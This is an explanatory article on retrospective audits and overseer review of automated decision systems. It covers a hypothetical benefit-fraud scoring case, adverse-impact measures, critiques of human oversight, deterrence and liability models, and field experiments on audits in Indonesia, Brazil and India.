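# Retrospective audit and overseer review of automated decision systems

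## What retrospective review is and who carries it out

Retrospective review is the examination of an automated decision system after it has begun to decide real cases. An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or case, or that produces the score or recommendation on which the decision is mainly based. Public bodies use such systems to award benefits and to choose whom to investigate, employers use them to sort job applicants, and online platforms use them to choose what people see. A retrospective audit is a structured examination of such a system's rules, records or results.

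The software does not have to use machine learning, since a list of fixed rules can also decide cases. A system can still count as an automated decision system when a person signs off on its decisions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force that in 2017 began using software to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS advises presuming that a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on the software's output, though it does not class every recommendation tool as an automated decision system.

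### A benefit-fraud system under review

A hypothetical benefits agency handles 40,000 housing support claims a year and buys software to look for fraud. The software gives each claim a score from 0 to 100. The agency has announced that it will investigate any claim scoring 80 or more and suspend payment until an investigator closes the case. The vendor that built the software is the developer, and the agency that uses it to make decisions is the deployer. An agency that writes its own software is both. The scoring model and the cut-off of 80 together form the decision policy, which is the rule or trained model that turns inputs into decisions. Suspending one household's payment in March is a single decision under that policy.

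After a year of complaints about an automated decision system, the national audit office sends in auditors. The office is an overseer, meaning a person or body outside the team that runs the system, with the authority or standing to examine and judge it.

The auditors begin by asking what the policy was. They learn that the vendor retrained the model in April and September, and that a manager lowered the cut-off to 75 in June because investigators had time to spare. The agency therefore ran four policies in one year, and the public had heard of only one. Some real models change more often than this invented one. The DRCF's *Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 discussion paper from a forum of four UK regulators, reports that some developers update models weekly or even daily, and warns that performance figures from before an update may not hold after it.

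Then they check whether the agency applied its policy. They draw 1,000 claims, run the stored inputs through the version in force on the day, and compare the results with what staff did. The two agree in 970 cases. In the other 30, one district office opened investigations although the scores were too low. This check tests for what Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues call procedural regularity in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), which the article's abstract explains as decision-making under announced rules, consistently applied in each case. The check is possible only because the invented agency kept a decision record for each claim, containing the inputs, the policy version, the output and what staff did with it.

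The third matter is outcomes. Investigators found fraud in 300 of the 2,000 claims they examined. The other 1,700 households went without payment for a time, although nobody established that they had done anything wrong. The agency also investigated claims from households with a foreign-born member at a higher rate, 800 of 8,000 (10 per cent) compared with 1,200 of the other 32,000 (3.75 per cent).

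The fourth inquiry is legal. Auditors examine whether the agency had the power to stop a payment before any finding of fraud, whether claimants got notice and a chance to reply, and whether the gap between the groups amounts to unlawful discrimination. They can assemble the facts, but only a court can give a binding answer. None of the four inquiries can replace another, because the agency could have applied an illegal rule without error, and a lawful, accurate rule can still be misapplied in one district office.

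*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes an audit of a real system at DUO, the Dutch agency that administers student finance, and lists the obstacles such audits usually face: restricted data, disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and uncertainty about which measure of fairness suits the case.

### Appeals and aggregate review

Suppose one of the 1,700 households appeals, and a tribunal finds that the agency counted the same wages twice and restores the payment. The tribunal has ruled on a single decision and may never learn that the same error appears in 400 other files. The audit team can show that the policy stops many payments without good reason, and stops more of them in one group, but it cannot tell a given household whether its own case was decided correctly.

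Appeals also give a skewed sample of a system's mistakes because they depend on people to bring them. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that a right to human review after the fact puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed. Many lack the means or knowledge to use the right, and those who do may wait a long time for a remedy. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that a system works well. Aggregate review does not depend on complaints, but it needs access to many cases at once.

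### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The most common aggregate measure compares the selection rates of different groups. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom a procedure selects. If an employer picks 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, here 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure works to one group's disadvantage. The employer's ratio is exactly 0.8, so it doesn't fall below the threshold, but it would have done so at 0.78 if the employer had picked 39 women.

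A single person can therefore move an employer across the threshold, and in groups of this size, so can chance alone. If men and women each had a 45 per cent chance of selection, a gap of ten or more would still occur in about one hiring round in six, so crossing the threshold is a reason to investigate further.

The impact ratio can also mislead when being selected is harmful. In the benefit-fraud case, households with a foreign-born member were about 2.7 times as likely as others to be investigated. But if auditors compare the shares of households that were not investigated, the rates are 90 per cent for households with a foreign-born member and 96.25 per cent for others. The impact ratio is then 0.94, well above four-fifths. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the second would miss the problem, so auditors have reason to publish the underlying rates.

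The rule's official standing in the United States is in doubt. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal opinions within the US Justice Department, concluded that the guidelines reflect an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination. On 16 October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent a final rule rescinding the interpretive parts of its version for White House review, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Those parts probably include the guidance on identifying adverse impact. Existing duties stay in place until a final rule takes effect. Private plaintiffs can still sue after that, because liability for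 disparate impact (harm to a group from a procedure that looks neutral) rests on Title VII itself, and state agencies can act under state law. Vendors' bias audits may also keep using the rule's arithmetic even if the guidelines are rescinded.

### Review before, during and after

Oversight can take place at three points. Before deployment, an overseer can assess whether the agency should use the system. Canada's federal government requires an impact assessment before a system goes into production, with scheduled updates afterwards, as Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). While the system runs, a person can check each output before it takes effect, which is what most laws mean by human oversight. Retrospective review takes place after decisions have accumulated.

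The EDPS regards the middle stage as potentially the most consequential, because an operator can still prevent the harm. In the invented agency, an investigator might glance at a claim scoring 82, see the double-counted wages, and let the payment go through. Green argues that people mostly cannot do this job. Of the 41 policy documents he examined from around the world, twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for human input that is "meaningful".

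Green argues that restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to evade, because even nominal human involvement satisfies the letter of these laws. Giving people real discretion does not solve the problem either. People show automation bias, a tendency to defer to a machine and scrutinise less themselves. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges do depart from risk scores, but often to detain defendants whom the tool would release, and often more harshly for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. None of the policies defines meaningful oversight, and the usual aids to it can backfire. In several studies, explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. Green sees an underlying mismatch in that agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, and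 then ask the same staff to catch its errors.

His second complaint is that a promise of human oversight makes a doubtful system easier to adopt, and when harm follows, the frontline worker is blamed. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software all blamed the officers' investigation.

The evidence on human oversight is mixed. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Some experiments also improved results by having people commit to a provisional judgment before they saw the software's. Green calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question. Much of his material comes from laboratory tasks and American courtrooms, so it may not carry over to a benefits office. Later work supports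 his doubts about oversight, however. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestion was wrong. The findings justify distrust of an untested human check, but they do not show that every check must fail.

Green's proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, therefore shifts the burden of proof to the agency. The agency first writes a report that justifies using the algorithm at all. It must rule out some uses regardless of accuracy. For the rest, it must show that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes and that the decision does not depend on individual judgment that fixed rules cannot supply. If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show through experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, that they can oversee it. The agency then submits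 the report to the public or an elected body and may not use the algorithm without approval. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

This remedy works mainly before deployment, although Green also asks agencies for a plan to monitor human oversight afterwards, for instance by tracking overrides for racial disparities. A council that approved the invented fraud system in January would have approved the first model, with its cut-off of 80. It could not have known about the retraining, the lower cut-off in June or the habits of one district office, which could be found only by reviewing the system after deployment.

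### The overseers and their powers

Who that someone is determines what they can see and what happens next. Powers differ between countries, but the usual pattern is as follows.

| Overseer | Usual access | What can follow a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Code, data and colleagues, as far as managers allow | Advice that managers may ignore |
| Hired auditor | Whatever the contract or an audit law provides | A report or certificate for the client, sometimes public |
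| Regulator | Data, code, interviews and site visits under legal powers | Enforcement orders and often fines, within its remit |
| Audit office | Records and staff of public bodies | A public report to the legislature |
| Ombudsman | Case files and the agency's account of a complaint | Recommendations, usually not binding |
| Court | Evidence from the parties, including disclosure that a judge orders | Binding orders that quash decisions, stop a practice or award compensation |
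| Journalist or researcher | Public records, leaks, and tests from outside | Publicity |

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) treats compliance staff as internal overseers, and treats regulators, civil society groups and affected individuals as external ones. Internal overseers know the system best, but they also depend most on the people they examine. A compliance unit counts as an overseer only if it is separate from the team that runs the system.

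Hired auditors have a milder version of the same problem, because the client often chooses and pays them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems on five features: how the audit's target and scope are set, how independent the auditor is, what access and legal protection the auditor has, what professional standards apply, and what anyone must do with the results. Every audit system it surveyed had some route to otherwise confidential information, which audits of algorithms often lack. The DRCF found few agreed standards outside heavily regulated sectors such as health and aviation. In its view, an audit without such standards can offer advice but not assurance. Some laws now specify parts of the arrangement. New York City's hiring-tool law, for example, requires a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor.

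Regulators have stronger formal powers. The UK competition authority can demand data and code and compel people to attend interviews, and the UK data protection regulator can run tests on a company's premises. Australia's competition regulator inspected the ranking algorithm of Trivago, a hotel comparison site, and found that it favoured hotels paying Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. But legal powers are of limited use to a regulator without the staff to exercise them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* notes that many regulators had never had to inspect an algorithm, and finds gaps in their powers and skills.

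Journalists and researchers mostly work with black-box access: they can submit inputs and see outputs, but cannot see the code, the model or internal records. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal set up 100 automated accounts on TikTok to see what the platform would recommend. Outsiders can run such tests without permission, but at some legal risk. *Access Denied* (2025) describes companies that use the law to retaliate against outside auditors, and public bodies that rarely release information about their algorithms despite freedom-of-information rules. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, the Royal Statistical Society offered to review it but, according to the EDPS, faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

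The European Union's Digital Services Act gives "vetted researchers" access to study the risks of very large platforms, though *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) predicts that these powers will stay tied to specific tasks. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls for wider access that would include civil society groups and journalists. None of this would help a researcher examine the hypothetical fraud system, because a benefits agency is not a platform.

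What these overseers can achieve depends on three things. The first is whether review, or the prospect of it, changes what developers do. The second is how responsiveness to public pressure and law affects whether a system is acceptable, meaning that the people subject to it have good reason to accept its authority and do not merely put up with it. The third is what a system must record or prove while it is running so that somebody can inspect it later.

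## Why the prospect of review might change a developer's choices

A developer that expects an overseer to examine its system later has a reason to repair flaws now, as long as the repair costs less than the trouble it avoids. This reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment, as Agarwal, Lin and colleagues recount in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026). A developer that knows of a flaw faces a similar choice, where the gain is the money saved by not repairing it.

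### The deterrence model

Let C be the cost of repair, p the chance that an overseer reviews the system, q the chance that a review finds the flaw, and L the developer's loss if it does. L can include fines, damages and lost contracts. Leaving the flaw alone then has an expected cost of p × q × L, and a developer that cares only about average costs will repair it when

C < p × q × L.

Suppose the vendor of the benefit-fraud software learns that its model counts some wages twice. Retraining and retesting would cost $200,000, a review would have a 0.5 chance of finding the error, and discovery would cost the vendor $2 million. If the chance of review is 0.05, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.5 × $2 million = $50,000, which is less than the cost of repair, so the vendor leaves the error in place. If the chance of review is 0.4, the expected loss is $400,000, and the vendor saves money by fixing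 the error. The vendor's decision changes when the chance of review reaches 0.2.

Because the fine is multiplied by the chance of detection, even a huge fine has no effect if nobody ever checks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses almost the same condition for firms that hold personal data. A firm complies when k < ρ(F + L), where k is the cost of compliance, ρ the chance of detection, F the fine and L a further loss. The paper treats detection as a stronger deterrent than the fine. The formula supports this, since raising ρ by a tenth raises the expected loss by a tenth, while raising F by a tenth raises it by less because L doesn't change.

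The same work gives an example of how repeated audits raise the chance of detection. An auditor inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls and has a 0.8 chance of spotting a fault in any control inspected. The chance of catching a given fault is 0.32 in one audit and 0.686 over three yearly audits, if the auditor makes a fresh selection each year. An auditor who inspected the same 8 controls every time would never find a fault in the other 12.

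The vendor's choice also depends on how long it plans to sell the model. If the yearly chance of review is 0.05, the chance of discovery is 0.025 in any one year but about 0.12 over five years, which brings the expected loss to about $238,000. Ignoring interest, the vendor should repair the model if it plans to sell it for five years, but not if it will replace it next year.

The model depends on some assumptions that often fail. The developer has to know about the flaw, or at least think it worth paying to look for one. It acts on its own estimate of p, which may be far from the true probability. The party that can repair the flaw must also bear the loss. If the contract makes the benefits agency responsible for all legal claims, the vendor's L may be close to zero even though only the vendor can retrain the system.

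Overseers make choices as well. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which studies whether companies really delete people's data from trained models, treats the audit as a game in which neither side sees the other's move, since many audits are unannounced. Agarwal and colleagues point out that heavier penalties deter violations but also make auditing less rewarding, because an auditor who finds few violations still pays for each inspection and risks false accusations. In equilibrium, the auditor inspects just often enough to leave the other side indifferent between complying and violating. For the vendor that means p = 0.2, and if L doubled to $4 million, p would fall to 0.1. The rate of compliance would not change, because in this model it depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs.

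Agarwal and colleagues built their model for training language models in pairs, with one solving problems and the other checking the answers. They note that the two sides will not generally settle at this equilibrium. The result also does not hold for an auditor with a fixed duty to inspect. But it gives a reason to doubt that higher fines alone will increase compliance, particularly where the overseer can choose to inspect less.

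### Liability after harm and regulation before it

The loss L has to come from somewhere. Under liability, a court makes the developer pay after harm has occurred. Under regulation, an authority requires precautions beforehand. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, compares the two mathematically. A firm spends x on care, and the more it spends, the smaller the chance a(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society minimises x + a(x) × h. A firm that faces only liability minimises

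x + a(x) × s × min(h, y),

where s is the chance that a victim sues and y is the value of the firm's assets. The last term is the smaller of h and y, since a firm cannot pay out more than it owns. If the harm would be $10 million, the firm owns $2 million and victims sue in one case out of four, the firm takes care as though the harm were only $500,000.

Shavell, with health and environmental risks in mind, explains that victims may not sue when a harm is hard to trace to its source or is spread across many people. Harms from automated decisions can have both features. A rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved, and the loss from one wrong rejection may be too small to justify a lawsuit. The limit on assets applies to AI companies too. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which proposes capped liability for developers of the most advanced AI models,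 notes that solvency usually limits what a liable party pays even without a cap.

Regulation avoids both problems because a firm must meet the standard before it may operate. But in Shavell's model, the regulator does not know how much harm each firm could do, so it sets one standard to suit the average firm. Low-risk firms then spend too much on care and high-risk firms too little. Liability has the advantage of relying on firms, which know their own risks better. Shavell finds that using both is generally best. The regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier firms above it. Liability adds nothing to regulation if suits are very unlikely or firms have almost no assets, and regulation adds nothing to liability if every victim sues and every firm can pay.

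In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell shows that courts save effort by examining conduct only after harm has occurred, and can therefore examine it in more detail. That advantage disappears if nobody notices the harm.

Writers on AI disagree about which approach deserves more attention. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) gives reasons to regulate in advance, including that AI harms may stay hidden for a long time and that prevention is better than compensation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) objects that even sophisticated assessments cannot reliably predict harms that appear only in real use.

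Retrospective audits can fill some of the gap. An auditor does not have to wait for a victim to sue, and can use records of real decisions that no regulator could have had before launch. An audit may also ease the problem of limited assets, but only if it happens before the developer goes bankrupt. A flaw that lasts a month does less harm than one that lasts five years, so if the audit is early, the developer may still be able to pay for the harm.

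### Routine inspection and complaints

An overseer with a limited budget must decide which systems to examine. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, describe two ways for the US Congress to supervise federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain, and steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argue that Congress has good reason to prefer fire alarms. Citizens and interest groups do the monitoring at their own expense, and a complaint shows who was harmed. Complaints also help when a law's goals are so vague that an inspector might not recognise a violation.

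Alarms can also deter, because an official who expects a complaint may behave better even if none ever comes, as Cameron and Gordon explain in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (2021). In the deterrence model, a good complaints procedure raises p and requires little of the overseer.

But people can complain about a system only if they know it affected them. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10,000 applicants. If one in fifty knows that software scored them, and one in twenty of those complains, ten complaints arrive, perhaps at ten different employers. Each looks like an ordinary complaint from a disappointed applicant, so the tool's developer has little reason to expect a review, however bad the tool is.

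Better notice would produce more complaints, but complaints would still miss some errors. *Accountable Algorithms* points out that people who check only their own cases cannot detect discrimination and have no reason to report an error in their favour. Cameron and Gordon describe similar work by the economist Canice Prendergast on public services, where clients complain when they are wrongly refused benefits but not when they are wrongly granted them. An agency that is reviewed only when someone complains could therefore learn to approve doubtful claims. People can also raise too many alarms. In a model of American appeal courts that Cameron and Gordon discuss, a judge with extreme views dissents so often that the higher court stops paying attention.

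Complaints therefore suit errors that a person can see in their own case, such as a wrong address or a missing payslip. To find errors in a hidden score or differences between groups, somebody has to inspect a sample of cases without waiting for a complaint.

### Laws that courts settle case by case

*Accountable Algorithms* explains why a developer often cannot avoid later review by proving in advance that its system follows the law. Programmers usually work from a specification, a precise description of what the software should do, and count any departure from it as a bug, but laws rarely provide such a description. Legislators may agree on vague wording because they could not win a majority for anything more exact, because they want room for situations they have not foreseen, or because they do not know how to solve a problem and prefer to let others experiment. For example, one US statute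 requires telephone companies to get a customer's "approval" before they use certain personal information, and leaves a federal agency to define the word. American courts then fill in the details of vague laws one dispute at a time.

Suppose a statute lets a benefits agency suspend a payment on "reasonable suspicion" of fraud. The vendor can prove that its software suspends every claim scoring 80 or more, but it can't prove that a score of 80 amounts to reasonable suspicion if no court has ruled on that. *Accountable Algorithms* therefore advises computer scientists to build systems that others can review later, as well as systems that meet a specification. The article also describes cryptographic methods that can prove some properties without a court ruling, such as that an agency fixed its rule before it knew who the applicants were and applied the same rule to everyone.

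Automation also makes vague laws riskier. A caseworker who misreads a statute affects only her own cases, but a programmer's reading applies to every claim until someone changes the code. The programmer may know little about benefits policy and does not answer to voters. The article suggests that agencies publish guidance for developers and that software carry an expiry date to force a fresh look, though it acknowledges that these dates may not lead to real reconsideration.

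Legal ambiguity makes later judgment necessary, but it can also weaken deterrence. If the vendor with a 0.4 chance of review faces only an even chance that a court would treat the flaw as unlawful, and the $2 million loss depends on that ruling, the expected loss drops from $400,000 to $200,000, exactly the cost of repair. Whether the vendor repairs the flaw or waits for the ruling may then depend on how cautious it is.

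Waiting until after launch to correct discrimination carries a legal risk in the United States. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion test for firefighters because minority candidates had passed at about half the rate of white candidates, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled against the city. According to *Accountable Algorithms*, an agency that corrects an algorithm's discriminatory results afterwards could face the same kind of challenge. The Court did not object to designing a test to be fair before it is given. Developers therefore have a reason to look for such problems before launch, even if they expect a review later.

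### How review can misfire

A developer can reduce its expected loss without repairing anything. At p = 0.4, the vendor could spend $200,000 on the repair or $60,000 on a storage policy that deletes the logs an auditor would need. If the policy cuts q from 0.5 to 0.1, the expected loss falls to $80,000 and the total cost is $140,000, less than the cost of the repair. At p = 0.05, the same policy would reduce the expected loss by only $40,000, less than the policy costs, so the vendor would leave both the flaw and the logs alone. On these figures alone, the higher chance of review leads the vendor to hide the flaw. Companies can also limit what outsiders collect. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) cites research on restrictions at X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta that leave "audit blind-spots".

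One answer is to make missing records count against the developer. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* discusses legal presumptions that shift part of the burden of proof to developers and deployers. If a court presumed that a system was defective unless its developer could show otherwise, deleting the logs would weaken the developer's defense. Such a rule would also disadvantage honest firms with poor archives, so it would need to specify clearly which records to keep.

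Developers may also improve the number that auditors check without fixing the underlying problem. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Suppose an audit compares only the shares of men and women who pass an automated screening. A vendor could let more women through but rank them at the bottom of the list that recruiters read. The impact ratio would improve while the number of women interviewed stayed the same. If audits follow a known schedule, a firm can also report accurately when it expects a check and less accurately in between.

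Auditors can have a financial incentive to hide flaws. An auditor who earns $50,000 a year from a client might lose five years of fees, $250,000 in all, by reporting a serious flaw. If a false clean report has a 10% chance of being exposed later, exposure must cost the auditor more than $2.5 million for honesty to be the better financial choice. Economists call it capture when an overseer comes to serve the party it oversees. Professional pride may still keep an auditor honest despite the payment arrangement. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work in the tradition of Becker that proposed paying enforcers enough to make collusion irrational.

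A weak audit can be worse than none if other people rely on it. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses the term "audit washing" for audits that give false assurance about bad or illegal practices. In the deterrence model, regulators may be less likely to review a vendor that has a certificate. If the certificate cuts the chance of a serious review from 0.4 to 0.1, the vendor's expected loss falls to $100,000 and it leaves the flaw in place.

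The think tank's main example from privacy law is the outside assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission requires in settlements with companies. These measure a company against its own goals, which is a looser test than an independent standard. One assessment suggested that Google had complied perfectly, although courts had ruled against the company several times during the period under review.

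Meta's civil rights audit, commissioned in 2018 when the company was still called Facebook, had a different weakness. The auditors were independent enough to publish a scathing 89-page report in 2020, but the company had made no binding promise to act on it, and its chief operating officer said it would not make every change they called for. The German Marshall Fund counts this as a risk of audit washing too. In the model, q was high and L was low, since the main consequence was embarrassment.

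Review can also deter too much. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as its example, argues that outside monitoring can make officials worry excessively about being investigated. Staff at a benefits agency with the same worry might ignore strong evidence of fraud or abandon a model that made fewer mistakes than they did.

### Predictions that evidence can test

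Random audits offer the clearest test of deterrence. If an overseer tells one group that an audit is certain and another that it is unlikely, p differs between the groups while repair costs and penalties are similar on average, so a difference in behaviour measures the effect of expecting review. Experiments that change how auditors are chosen and paid can test whether dependence on the client lowers q. Most of these experiments study people and firms in other fields, so their results apply to software developers only by analogy.

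Measuring commercial systems before and after a public audit can show whether developers fixed the flaws that auditors named. Comparing them with unaudited rivals helps to separate the audit's effect from ordinary upgrades, but it can't show whether the developer feared a fine, bad publicity or losing customers. Audit laws and ombudsman reports can test how much the developer's loss from an adverse review (L) matters, since some impose small penalties or none. If the model is right, many organisations are likely to ignore reviews with such weak penalties unless publicity or political pressure increases that loss.

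Repairs that a developer makes before a review are harder to observe. A clean audit may mean that the prospect of review led the developer to fix a flaw, that the system never had one, that the developer hid one, or that the auditor missed one. An independent second inspection of the same system can expose a weak first audit, but only records of what the developer knew and changed before the review can show that the prospect of review prompted the repair.

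## Field and laboratory experiments on auditing

Researchers have used large field experiments on road building, local government and factory pollution to test whether audits change behaviour. Villages, municipalities or factories were chosen at random to face an audit or a new kind of auditor. None of these experiments involved software.

### Raising the chance of an audit

The most direct test of deterrence took place in 608 Indonesian villages about to surface a dirt road with public money. In 283 of them, Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, raised the chance of a government audit from about 4 per cent to 100 per cent. Villagers heard about the audit after the budget was final but before construction began. The auditors would check the accounts, inspect the road and read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

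Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, while other staff asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. He compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some sand blows away even when none is stolen, so his team also built four short test roads from known quantities of materials to measure the normal loss.

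In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7 per cent of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages that were certain they would be audited. If audits had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about six times in a hundred. The evidence is stronger when the figures include culverts and retaining walls, but one way of analysing the road spending alone gives a drop of only 4.8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Olken concludes that the reduction was about eight percentage points.

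The threat of the audit seems to have been enough to reduce losses. Losses were similar in villages that auditors visited both during and after construction and in villages that saw no auditor until the engineers had finished measuring.

Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain, because being audited did not guarantee punishment. The auditors found fault with 90 per cent of villages, mostly over procedure. Half had not kept the daily spending ledger properly, for example, and 38 per cent had broken the rules on inviting bids. A missing receipt is suspicious but does not prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. The audits had the most effect where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken's estimates suggest that missing spending fell to about 6 per cent in those villages, which fits the idea that audits deter more when officials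 have more to lose from exposure.

Still, villages that scored one standard deviation better on the auditors' review of their paperwork had 5.5 percentage points less missing spending, while the auditors' score for the physical road had no clear relation to missing spending.

Officials may also have shifted some of their gains into jobs on the project, which the auditors did not examine. In audited villages, relatives of village officials became about 8 percentage points more likely to work on the road for pay, and relatives of the project head about 14 points more likely. Roughly 30 per cent of all households had such work. Olken suspects favouritism but does not consider the evidence conclusive, since a project head who feared an audit might also hire relatives because he trusted them to work well.

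The same experiment also tested monitoring by citizens. In some villages Olken's team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in others it added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but total missing spending fell by only two or three percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. The invitations did reduce missing wages, by 14 to 22 percentage points. Workers had a personal reason to object when someone took their pay, but no villager had a similar reason to object to missing gravel. The comment forms helped only when schools distributed them. Neighbourhood heads with ties to the village government seem to have favoured the project's supporters when handing them out.

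Each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. An audit probability below 100 per cent might have been better value, because costs rise steadily with the number of audits while the deterrent effect may level off. The experiment compared only 4 per cent with 100 per cent, so it did not measure what an intermediate probability such as 25 per cent would have achieved.

In a Brazilian experiment in May 2009, the federal comptroller's office (CGU) told 120 municipalities that it would choose 30 of them for an audit a year later, which raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points. Zamboni and Litschig found that the share of local purchasing processes involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 per cent, as summarised in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017). Even the possibility of an audit can therefore deter waste and corruption, at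 least for a year.

### After the auditors have left

Avis and colleagues study what municipalities do after an audit. The CGU has chosen municipalities by public lottery since 2003. The chance of selection in any one lottery is 1.3 per cent, according to *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends one or two weeks examining a random selection of federally funded projects, and the CGU publishes the team's report online.

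By February 2015 the CGU had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so the lottery had picked some of them more than once. Avis and colleagues compared municipalities being audited for the first time with others that had been audited before. Both groups faced the same risk of selection, so the comparison measures the effect of a past audit rather than of a higher audit probability.

A past audit reduced corruption by about 8 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent in Indonesia, both measured as proportional changes. A past audit probably has this effect because mayors do not know how often future audits will happen, and raise their estimate after seeing one. They also appear to learn from audits of their neighbours. Where local media could spread the news, an audit of one more neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent.

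Past audits also raised the likelihood of legal action by 20 per cent. In Avis and colleagues' statistical model of mayors' choices, fear of legal and other consequences outside elections explains 72 per cent of the fall in corruption. That share is less certain than the 8 per cent figure because it depends on the model's assumptions about how mayors think.

The audits did not reduce irregularities that count as mismanagement. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim studied the bureaucrats under these mayors and found only one short-run improvement, in managerial practices, which lasted four years and appeared only in highly corrupt municipalities. The Brazilian audits therefore gave mayors a reason to steal less, but there is little evidence that they made local government more competent.

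The effect may also fade, particularly if officials know when the auditors will come. Avis and colleagues cite research in Puerto Rico, where audit reports published shortly before an election reduced municipal corruption, but the improvement had disappeared by later rounds of audits.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An audit deters only if the auditor reports accurately. In Gujarat, India, factories that could pollute heavily had to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although honest measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently reported readings they had not taken.

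The experiment covered 473 plants over two years and changed the rules for about half of them. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

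At plants under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. An auditor who wanted to please a client without attracting attention would choose numbers in that range.

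Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent across all pollutants. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

The experiment cannot show which of the new rules changed the reports, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules support each other. An auditor on a higher fee could still invent readings if nobody checked them, and checks would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win the next client. Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began. But the researchers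 did not randomise that change, so something else could have caused the jump.

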